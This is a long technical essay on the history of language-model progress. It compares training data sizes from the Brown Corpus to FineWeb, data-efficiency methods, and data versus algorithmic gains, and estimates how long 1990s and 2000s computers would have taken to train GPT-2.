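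Part of the break could come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) is concerned that the record may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokeniser after GPT-4, which would alter the loss per token. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it. He reads the record as showing little change in pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then a large improvement starting with GPT-5.3.

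If the break is real, it could have several causes. In *gw's Shortform*, a forum commenter, gw (2026), suggests a mundane one, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at about the same time. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. But gw's explanation combines better methods with more compute, and gw does not estimate how much each contributed.

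The losses alone are weak evidence of what caused the improvement. If Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of −0.050 applied to this text, a fall from 0.90 to 0.744 in one year would be equivalent to using about 45 times the compute. OpenAI could have achieved that with 45 times as much compute, a design 45 times as efficient, training text that better resembles its own code, or some mixture of these. The figure of 45 is only an illustration, because the exponent comes from web text and may be quite different for code.

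Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 study and now chief science officer at Anthropic, responded with his own company's curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, plots loss against time, as OpenAI did. Neither plot can separate architecture from other causes, because the horizontal axis shows only time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training compute in place of the date. That would show how much of the improvement came from more compute, but it would not separate the effects of better architecture from those of better text.

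## Data: from million-word corpora to the web

Researchers in the 1990s worked with millions of words of text, and developers now work with trillions. This difference could explain much of the gap between the old networks and today's models, but only if the old networks could have learned from more text.

### How much text there was

The Brown Corpus, used to train both NETgram and one of Bengio's networks, dates from 1964. According to Francis and Kucera's *Manual of Information* (1964), it has 1,014,312 words in 500 samples of American prose, all printed in 1961. The text was entered on punched cards that held 70 characters each. The coding system had no lower-case letters, so every real capital needed an asterisk in front of it. At about six characters per word, including the space, the corpus must have filled some 86,000 cards. Francis and Kucera also got permission from the copyright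 holder of every protected sample.

By the 1990s newspapers were producing their text on computers, so nobody had to retype it. In 1993 Mitchell Marcus and colleagues published the Penn Treebank, a corpus of about 4.5 million words with grammatical annotation. Speech researchers had roughly 40 million words from the *Wall Street Journal* of 1987 to 1989. Goodman's 2001 study of n-gram models used up to 284 million words of business news.

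The web was larger still. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page described a prototype of Google that had fetched 24 million pages, totaling 147.8 gigabytes. WebText2, the collection of web pages that Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020, has 96 gigabytes. The Google collection held less usable text than its size suggests, because much of a raw web page is formatting code and many pages are copies of others. But even if only a third of it was usable text, it contained about eight billion words.

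WebText2's 16.2 billion words come to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. The table uses that ratio to convert the other collections.

| Collection | Words | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brown Corpus, 1964 | 1 million | 1.4 million |
| Penn Treebank, 1993 | 4.5 million | 6.4 million |
| AP News, 1995–96 (Bengio's training text) | 14 million | 20 million |
| *Wall Street Journal*, 1987–89 | 40 million | 57 million |
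| Business news (Goodman, 2001) | 284 million | 400 million |
| WebText2 (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) | 16.2 billion | 22.9 billion |
| FineWeb | 13 trillion | 18.5 trillion |

FineWeb, a public collection of cleaned web text with duplicates removed, is about 13 million times as large as the Brown Corpus, based on the size given in *Repetition Mismatch* (2026). It is only a rough guide to the unpublished training sets of frontier developers.

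### What a small corpus costs

Kaplan and colleagues measured the effect of the amount of text separately from that of compute. They trained a transformer of about 700 million parameters on parts of WebText2, from 22 million tokens up to nearly all of it, and stopped each run when the loss on unseen text no longer fell. With D for the number of tokens, the results follow a power law:

loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

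| Training text (tokens) | Predicted loss | Perplexity per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 5.43 | 230 |
| 22 million | 4.05 | 57 |
| 1 billion | 2.82 | 17 |
| 23 billion | 2.09 | 8 |

Ten times the text lowers the loss by about 20 percent.

The first row is an extrapolation, and probably a poor one. Kaplan and colleagues trained no models on so little text, and their smallest dataset, about 20 million tokens, already failed to fit a broader version of the law. They suspect that such small datasets behave differently, since one pass through 20 million tokens took only 40 updates of the weights; a pass through a million would take two. The law also breaks down for very large datasets. For a text the size of FineWeb, it predicts a loss of 1.1, far below the 1.9 that Gundlach and colleagues consider unavoidable on web text.

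The broader version adds N, the number of parameters:

loss = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^0.738 + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

As the model grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second stays where it is. A fixed amount of text therefore puts a floor under the loss, however large the network:

| Parameters | Loss with 100 million tokens | Loss with 10 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 4.03 | 3.92 |
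| 100 million | 3.51 | 2.79 |
| 10 billion | 3.48 | 2.23 |
| No limit | 3.48 | 2.16 |

Increasing a model from 100 million to 10 billion parameters hardly helps when it is trained on 100 million tokens, but lowers the loss by about 0.55 when it is trained on 10 billion tokens.

The top row matters more for the 1990s. A network with a million parameters gains almost nothing from a hundred times more text because it lacks the capacity to learn much more. Even a million parameters is a high figure for the period. Bengio's AP News network had only about 30,000, excluding its vocabulary tables, which the formula does not count. The formula cannot give that network's loss because its design was different, but the network did not overfit on AP News, which also suggests that it was not short of text.

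The floor in the table applies to one training method. Kaplan and colleagues used the same mild protection against overfitting in every run and did not tune it, so a better method might get below that floor with the same 100 million tokens.

### Getting more from the same text

The NanoGPT Slowrun, a challenge from the research company Q Labs, tests this. Entrants get 100 million tokens of FineWeb, which is about 70 million words, a quarter of what Goodman had in 2001. They can use as much compute as they like, and they try to reach the lowest loss on unseen text.

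A single model stops improving after a few passes through so little text. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains many models and averages their predictions. To avoid training each one from scratch, it raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles of two passes and saves a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. The high learning rate at the start of a cycle pushes the model away from its last solution, so the copies differ enough to make different errors. After a few cycles, each new copy also learns to match the probabilities that the previous copy gave to every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token that came next. *q0* uses held-out text to set each copy's weight in the average.

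| Method | Passes through the text | Loss | Data efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight separate models, averaged | 256 | 3.048 | 10 times |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | 12 times |
| q0, longer training | 960 | 2.987 | 12.9 times |

The last column compares each result with nanochat, an open recipe for training small models. A gain of 12.9 means that nanochat would need 1.29 billion tokens to reach the same loss. Most of the gain already appears in the first row, which uses only strong regularisation (penalties that discourage memorising), many passes over the data and plain averaging.

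Extra computation can make up for missing text, but inefficiently. Each model has 1.8 billion parameters, 18 for every token of text, and 960 passes take about 10²¹ FLOP by the usual rule. That is nearly as much as the standard run for a model of GPT-2's size. Training a single such model on one pass through 1.29 billion fresh tokens would take about one seventy-fifth of the computation. In the 1990s, computing power was also much scarcer than text.

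BabyLM, an annual contest, limits both the amount of training text and its repetition. Children learn a language from less than 100 million words, and *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), on the first contest, reports that ordinary large models need three or four orders of magnitude more. The main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words of training text. Since 2025, the contest has also limited repetition to ten passes through a corpus of the maximum size, and *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the same limits for this year's English tracks.

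Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report these average scores on language tests:

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 design, standard training | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT (one of several versions) | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Winning entry | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT, which won the contest in 2024 and served as a baseline in 2025, is a transformer trained both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one. It did better when trained on 10 million words than the GPT-2 design did on 100 million. The organisers call their GPT-2 training naive, so some of that lead comes from tuning. Even so, the result shows how much the method matters when training text is scarce. Training GPT-BERT on 10 million words took about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, only seven times as much as Bengio's AP News network, which makes it one of the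 closest examples of a modern design at the scale of the 1990s. The contest does not measure perplexity on Bengio's texts, so the two networks cannot be compared directly.

These models learn grammar better than facts. BLiMP tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair a higher probability. Some of the models trained on 100 million words did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on the 2026 leaderboard in early May was 80.75 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On a similar test of basic knowledge about the world, the 2025 models scored below 60 percent. A corpus of 1990s size seems to contain enough examples of most grammatical rules, but it mentions most facts rarely or never, and no architecture can recover a fact missing from the training text.

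The organisers also wanted to use plain prompts for some tests that normally require further training, but the models couldn't do the prompted versions. Learning a task from examples in the prompt depends on attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it. Charpentier and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which such heads appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. If that holds generally, a transformer in 1995 would never have developed this ability, one of its most useful, even though its architecture allowed it. But the 2.5 billion includes repeated tokens, so many passes through a smaller text might be enough. BabyLM can't be used to test this because it limits repetition.

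### Better text or better methods

The quality of training text has also improved, and estimates of progress in "algorithms" usually include the resulting gains. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data accounts for most of the recent gains. Its main example is the Chinese model Qwen3, which is much better than Meta's Llama 2 although their architectures are almost the same. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on more text, including a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions similar to what the benchmarks test.

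Millidge admits to offering no detailed evidence, and the example has a weakness. A model trained on questions like those in a test will score better on that test, but the higher score is little evidence of how well it predicts other text. Ho and colleagues estimated the 22,000-fold gain from losses on Wikipedia and newspaper text, which training on exam questions would barely improve. Epoch AI finds the case for data plausible but doubts that the effect is large enough to explain the measured progress, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic text and still found very fast progress.

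Millidge also proposed settling the question by training old and new model recipes (architecture, optimiser and training settings) on old and new text with the same compute. Patel and Han did this in 2026, using one public recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest corpus is OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The latest is Ultra-FineWeb, made up of the pages that a trained classifier selected as the most useful from a far larger crawl.

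They trained models on combinations of corpus and recipe with compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, choosing the best model size for each budget. Loss on a fixed text would have favoured models trained on whichever corpus resembled it most, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 corpus with the 2025 one gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and replacing the recipe gave a gain of 3.7.

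At about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP they filled in the whole grid, seven recipes by seven corpora, and fitted a simple sum:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the corpus

This explains 88 percent of the variation in the scores, so a better corpus adds about as many points with an old recipe as with a new one, and it makes little difference which change comes first. The remaining 12 percent includes noise, since each cell had only one run.

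Measured in compute, the gains from the newer recipe and the newer corpus do overlap. If they were independent, the 2025 recipe and corpus together would be about 44 times (12.0 × 3.7) as efficient as the 2019 pair. Patel and Han estimate a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. A possible reason is that the combined system matches the old one at a much smaller compute budget, where a better recipe may help less. Gundlach and colleagues saw something similar when they changed several parts of a transformer at once.

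Patel and Han think the result understates what model research has contributed. Much of that research made larger runs possible by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Such work has no visible effect in a small run that would have been stable anyway. They also expect text quality to matter less in large models, which have spare capacity for low-quality text. A developer who filters strictly may have to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which can be worse than training once on more text of lower quality.

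Patel and Han's choice of tests also affected the results. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions, patents and code, scored much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. This makes sense if the tests are questions in everyday English, and a programming test would probably have ranked the two datasets differently. The scores also depend on the learning rate, which Patel and Han could only partly tune.

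More basically, the experiment barely tests the effect of having more text, so it can't explain much about the 1990s. With about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses some six billion tokens, fewer than even the 2019 corpus contains. The factor of 12 therefore reflects almost entirely the quality of the text. Researchers in the 1990s already had carefully edited prose in the Brown Corpus and newspapers, but they had little of it.

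### Why text depends on computing

The amount of text grew partly because computing became cheaper. People wrote most of the web's text on inexpensive computers, and other computers stored and transmitted it. A typical desktop disk of the mid-1990s held about a gigabyte, so WebText2 would have filled nearly a hundred of them, while the whole Brown Corpus takes up six megabytes.

Improving the quality of text also takes computing power. Scoring pages with a neural classifier requires a forward pass over every token, at 2 FLOP per parameter. Even with a small classifier of 100 million parameters, one pass through FineWeb would take about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, three times as much as the standard training run for a model of GPT-2's size. Developers can use much simpler classifiers, but generating synthetic text requires a capable language model. So does distillation, in which a small model learns from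 a large one's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute, but the teacher had to be trained first.

Text also helps little if a researcher's computer is too slow to process it. Bengio and colleagues' network, running on their 40 processors, would have taken twelve weeks to make a single pass through Goodman's 284 million words of business news.

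## What the computers of the time could have trained

A faster computer would have let Bengio's network train on more text. Better methods might also have made up for a slow computer. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tested a version of this idea in 2022. He rebuilt the 1989 network that Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used to read handwritten zip codes, then improved it with methods developed since.

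### A network of 1989 with the methods of 2022

The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images of digits. Training took three days on a Sun workstation in 1989, while Karpathy's laptop finished in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times as fast. One forward pass takes about 64,000 multiplications, so the whole run took about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, twice as much as Elman's experiment. The workstation therefore averaged about 250,000 FLOP per second.

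Nobody seems to have kept the original images, so Karpathy made substitutes by shrinking digits from MNIST. His copy of the network misread 82 of the 2,007 test images, compared with 102 in 1989. He then added one improvement after another:

| Version | Passes through the images | Test errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 1989 network, rebuilt | 23 | 82 |
| Plus a modern loss function | 23 | 87 |
| Plus the AdamW optimiser | 23 | 72 |
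| Plus random shifts of the images by a pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Plus dropout and rectified linear units | 80 | 32 |

Newer methods removed about 60 percent of the errors without a larger network or any new images. They required extra passes through the training images, which would have lengthened the training in 1989 from three days to almost 12.

More data also helped. With 50,000 images, the network without the new methods made 54 errors, and the improved one made 24. But the first of these runs went through the images 100 times, about 30 times as much training as in 1989, and would have taken the Sun workstation three months. Differences of a few errors mean little on a test this small, and Karpathy judged every change on the same test images.

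None of the gains came from residual connections, normalisation layers or attention. Karpathy tried a miniature transformer of about the same size, but it could not match the old design. He thinks residual connections and normalisation matter only in much larger networks. This agrees with Kaiming He and colleagues' finding that residual connections made almost no difference to the final error at 18 layers.

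The result applies only partly to text. Most of the improvement came from the shifted images and dropout, which both reduce overfitting. Bengio and colleagues ran out of computing time before their AP News network showed any overfitting, so a better optimiser would have helped more than dropout.

### GPT-2 on the fastest machines

GPT-2 is a useful target for a calculation because it is small by current standards. The blogger dynomight collects four estimates of its training compute, from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and settles on 10²¹. The main uncertainty is how many times OpenAI went through its 40 gigabytes of text. The lowest estimate is based on one pass. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach cites claims of 12, 20 and 100 passes and uses 10, which also gives about 10²¹ FLOP.

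According to a note by Karpathy that Willison (2026) quotes, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. At the top speed Gundlach gives for these processors, they could have done about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, which is an upper limit on the compute used in that training run.

The fastest computer of the late 1990s was ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories. It did about 10¹² FLOP per second, so training GPT-2 on it would have taken 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years. Estimates of GPT-2's training compute vary, which puts the time anywhere from 6 to 79 years. ASCI Red went into full operation in 1997, and Sandia retired it in 2006. BlueGene/L, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in late 2005 and would have needed 41 days.

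Computers could have trained smaller models sooner. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters. Karpathy trained a model of this size on 10 billion tokens in 90 minutes, using eight graphics processors (Willison, 2024). By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

### The same models with today's methods

Those figures are for the 2019 design. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that began in 2024, shows how much less compute later methods need to train a model of this size. Entrants try to reach a loss of 3.28 (a perplexity of about 27) on held-out web text as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Karpathy's original program took 45 minutes, and by January 2025 the record was three minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists changes that contributed, including the Muon optimiser, rotary position encoding, extra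 skip connections and attention windows that widen during training. *Aster* (2026) reports that an AI research system cut the time to 95.2 seconds, and Wang (2026) reports a time of 77.34 seconds in June.

Gundlach used AI models to estimate the arithmetic in each record-setting run. The estimated total fell about 30-fold. Faster software and better use of the processors sped up the runs by a factor of only 1.1. The latest recipe therefore needs roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is also about how much eight H100s do in 77 seconds at 40 percent of their top speed.

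A factor of 30 is much larger than the factor of 3.7 that Patel and Han found for changes in design and training from 2019 to 2025. The speedrun probably overstates how much the methods help in general, because entrants tune everything for one model size and one target. Its founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work in larger models.

In January 2026, Karpathy also used some of these methods to beat the largest GPT-2's average score on 22 tests, with three hours of training on eight H100s for about $73. At 40 percent of their top speed, the chips would have done about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thirtieth of the compute used to train the original. Better training text probably accounts for part of this reduction.

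The table shows how long each job would have taken. For comparison, it includes the 40 processors that Bengio and colleagues used, at the 2.3 billion FLOP per second they reached in the AP News run. The times for the supercomputers assume that they ran at full speed.

| Training job | FLOP | Bengio's 40 processors | ASCI Red, 1997 | BlueGene/L, 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, as in 2019 | 10²¹ | 14,000 years | 32 years | 41 days |
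| GPT-2's test score, 2026 methods | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 480 years | 1.1 years | 35 hours |
| Smallest GPT-2, original program | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 100 years | 86 days | 7 hours |
| Same loss, speedrun recipe | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 3.4 years | 3 days | 15 minutes |

So a researcher with today's methods and a few days on the world's fastest computer in 1997 might have trained a model as good as the smallest GPT-2. By the usual rule, the speedrun recipe trains on a few hundred million tokens, about as many as Goodman's collection of business news contained. Matching the largest GPT-2 would have taken at least a year on the same computer.

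### Utilisation, memory and competing uses

These times are too short, because programs rarely run a supercomputer at full speed. MIT FutureTech assumes 25 percent of full speed for a supercomputer from 2012 and 40 percent for current processors. At 25 percent, training GPT-2 would take about 127 years on ASCI Red and 165 days on BlueGene/L. The speedrun recipe would take 12 days on ASCI Red and an hour on BlueGene/L.

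Memory is another difficulty. Training a model with an optimiser such as AdamW requires storing four numbers for each parameter: the weight, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, GPT-2 needs 24 gigabytes, not counting activations. ASCI Red had 1,212 gigabytes, but it was spread over some 4,600 nodes with about a quarter of a gigabyte each, and a node could reach another's memory only by exchanging messages. A programmer would have had to split each copy of GPT-2 across about a hundred nodes.

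In 2018 and 2019, engineers developed the standard ways of splitting large models across processors. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists three of them and the hardware their inventors used, which was each time more than ten thousand times as fast as ASCI Red. The smallest GPT-2 would have been easier to split, since it needs about two gigabytes of memory, or eight of ASCI Red's nodes.

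The US government had also bought both supercomputers for other work, to simulate nuclear weapons, which it had stopped testing in 1992. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) that nobody would use the largest machines for AI, because physical simulations had no cheaper substitute. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern looked for deep learning research done on Summit, then one of the fastest supercomputers, and found almost nothing outside materials science and biology.

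A laboratory could hardly have bought enough machines either. It would have needed about 127 computers like ASCI Red, running at 25 percent of full speed, to train GPT-2 within a year. Moravec gives $20 million as the price of a top machine in 1998, so 127 of them would have cost about $2.5 billion. Dynomight gives a price of $290 million for BlueGene/L, but that figure is for a contract that also covered a second supercomputer, ASC Purple.

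### Old PCs and chatbots

People have recently run language models on much less powerful computers. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes a Pentium II computer with 128 megabytes of memory that ran two tiny models, which write simple stories and use the design of Meta's Llama. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Windows 98 can run Meta's Llama AI model on just 128MB* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as saying of such a demonstration that old PCs "could literally have been smart all this time".

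But running a model takes far less work than training it. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, which is a third of the work of training on one, and a model has to be trained on a whole collection of text. The last column below assumes 20 training tokens per parameter and the same speed as in EXO Labs' tests.

| Parameters | Tokens per second | Time to write 100 tokens | Time to train |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
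| 260,000 | 39.31 | 2.5 seconds | 5 days |
| 15 million | 1.03 | 97 seconds | 28 years |
| 1 billion | 0.0093 | 3 hours | 200,000 years |

The billion-parameter model did not fit into memory, so its speed is an estimate based on a part that did fit and on the disk's read speed. EXO Labs used a plain C program, and better code might have run several times faster, but that would only reduce the 200,000 years to tens of thousands.

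The models that ran at a usable speed were not useful as chatbots. According to SupraLabs, a hobbyist ran a somewhat larger chat model, with 50 million parameters, at 1.3 tokens per second on a 26-year-old Athlon PC and described it as "somewhat silly and inconsistent". Andreessen's claim therefore holds only if someone had supplied the PC with an already trained model, and a model small enough to run on it would have disappointed the PC's owner.

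A few hobbyists have trained transformers on old machines. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) describes one who used a PDP-11 minicomputer. According to daily.dev, the network had 1,216 parameters, fitted into 32 kilobytes and learned to reverse a sequence of eight digits in about three and a half minutes. hammer32's *MacMind* describes a network of the same size that learned to rearrange a sequence on a 1989 Macintosh. These projects show that a researcher in 1979 could have trained an attention layer on a toy problem. But reversing a sequence is an ideal task for attention, because each output depends on a single input at another position, so success at it is little evidence of what such a network could do with language.

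### Three weeks for one run

Slow computers also limited how many designs researchers could compare. *Learning Curves*, by Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at Bell Labs, addressed this problem in 1993. Training a new network on all 60,000 of their images of handwritten digits took three weeks, so one computer could finish only 17 runs a year.

An obvious shortcut is to train every candidate on 10,000 images and keep the best. This can pick the wrong one, because a network that learns quickly from a few images may also stop improving sooner. Cortes and colleagues instead measured each network on several small sets of images and extrapolated, using two formulas:

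test error = a + b / lᵅ

training error = a − b / lᵅ

Here l is the number of training images, a is the error that both curves approach, b sets how far from a they start, and α sets how fast they approach it. Adding the two errors gives 2a, and subtracting them gives 2b / lᵅ.

Suppose a network has a test error of 5 percent and a training error of 1 percent with 2,500 training images, and a test error of 4 percent and a training error of 2 percent with 10,000. The two errors add up to 6 percent in both cases, so a is 3 percent. Their difference halves from 4 percentage points to 2 when the number of images quadruples, so α is one half. With 40,000 images, the difference should be 1 point and the test error 3.5 percent.

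Cortes and colleagues used this method on a modified version of LeNet, the Bell Labs digit reader. From three measurements on smaller sets of images, they predicted that the modified network, trained on all 60,000, would make less than half as many errors as the original. They then trained it on the full set, which took three weeks, and the result agreed well with the prediction. The power laws that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020 follow the same idea. The method let Bell Labs avoid training poor designs in full, but researchers still had to come up with a good design and test it.

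Current researchers can run far more experiments. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) described two weeks in which AI agents made about 10,000 training runs on one track of the speedrun. The agents reduced the number of training steps by 2 percent, from 2,990 to 2,930. A computer that took three weeks per run would need almost 600 years to make that many runs.

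Finding the transformer took fewer but larger experiments. Barnett calculates that all the models in Vaswani and colleagues' paper took a total of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That much computation would have taken more than a year on ASCI Red at full speed, about 40 hours on BlueGene/L, or 550 years on Bengio's 40 processors. Barnett also studied 36 innovations used in two leading open models, and about half of them took more compute to develop than GPT-2 took to train.

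These totals leave out unpublished experiments, so the actual research used more compute. But as Barnett points out, researchers with less compute would have used it more sparingly. Gundlach and colleagues measured a clear advantage of the transformer over the LSTM in runs as small as 10¹⁶ FLOP, and Bengio's processors could have completed one such run in 50 days. A group around 2000 could have discovered that attention works better than recurrence if it had thought of the design and been willing to devote months to a few comparisons.

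### Whether compute or ideas came first

Long before large language models, AI researchers disagreed about whether existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that his advisor, John McCarthy, thought they were, and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought they were far too slow. He first estimated that matching the brain would take about a trillion operations per second, when the computers available to AI researchers could do a million.

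MIT FutureTech take Moravec's side and argue that the efficiency of hardware was the main constraint for 70 years. By their calculation, the compute for a model such as Claude Opus would have cost 9 × 10²¹ of today's dollars on ENIAC, the American computer of 1946, which is about 70 million times the world's current annual output. On Titan, the fastest supercomputer of 2012, it would have cost $12 billion, and it now costs about $105 million. (They put the fall from 1946 to 2012 at 719 trillion-fold, but their own costs give about 750 billion-fold.)

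They also argue that the development of ideas depends on compute, because faster machines would have let promising methods produce impressive results sooner, and those results would have attracted researchers and money. They quote Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who wrote in 1990 that "speed limitations" kept neural networks relatively small.

In about 1981, Peter Norvig, later a director of research at Google, built a neural network with some fellow students at Berkeley after a visit from Hinton. It learned a toy problem, so they tried it on a real one, and it ran for a night and another day without success. They gave up and went back to programs built on hand-written knowledge. Gwern, who recounts Norvig's anecdote, estimates that a graphics processor of 2020 would do the same amount of arithmetic in about a millisecond.

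This is good evidence about the 1980s and 1990s, but weaker for later years. Training GPT-2 takes a hundred-thousandth of the compute of MIT FutureTech's example, so by their figures it would have cost about $120,000 on Titan in 2012. A large company could easily have paid that, yet GPT-2 did not appear for another seven years, so something other than fast enough machines was missing in 2012.

Dynomight argues that researchers did not know much better language models were possible. In 2000 nobody knew how to make language models much better, what that would cost or how good they might become. By contrast, the engineers of the Apollo programme understood the physics of a Moon landing before they asked for the money. Dynomight imagines survivors of a catastrophe who rebuild the technology of 2005 and remember only that 10²¹ FLOP of training on a lot of text gives a useful text generator. They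 would probably build one earlier than we did.

This explanation fits 2005 better than 1997. The survivors would have needed a few months on BlueGene/L, but decades on the computers of 1997. Even with a design as efficient as today's, they would have needed a year on the fastest machine of 1997. dynomight and MIT FutureTech agree that cheaper computing allowed more experiments, and that the results drew in people, ideas and money.

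A related dispute is about which computers matter. Robin Hanson, an economist, asked in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) whether Moravec meant that AI progress depends on the median researcher's computer. If it does, then the speed of ASCI Red hardly matters, because neural network researchers could not use it. Gwern similarly argues that supercomputers of the late 1990s could have done more impressive things than they did, but that no owner would have let researchers occupy one for years while they worked out how to train the networks.

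Gwern has taken both sides on whether the transformer was necessary. *The Scaling Hypothesis* calls transformers mostly a gain in efficiency and says that "even RNNs probably would've worked", given more compute and data. In a 2021 online discussion, Gwern argued instead that without transformers, a company would have spent $10 million on a giant recurrent network and seen it fail to improve much, leaving the field with models of under 100 million parameters. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that nobody can observe what would have happened, since it depends on what other researchers would have tried. Attention was already a popular addition to LSTMs by 2017, so without the transformer, someone might soon have found something close to it.

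The later view has some support from Gundlach and colleagues. By their curves, even BlueGene/L would have needed almost 70 years to train an LSTM as good as GPT-2. But those curves come from one-layer LSTMs, and Danieli and colleagues' results with deep recurrent networks support Gwern's 2020 view. A company enlarging the recurrent networks of 2016 might have kept going if it had also made them deep and easy to train, but otherwise it might well have given up.
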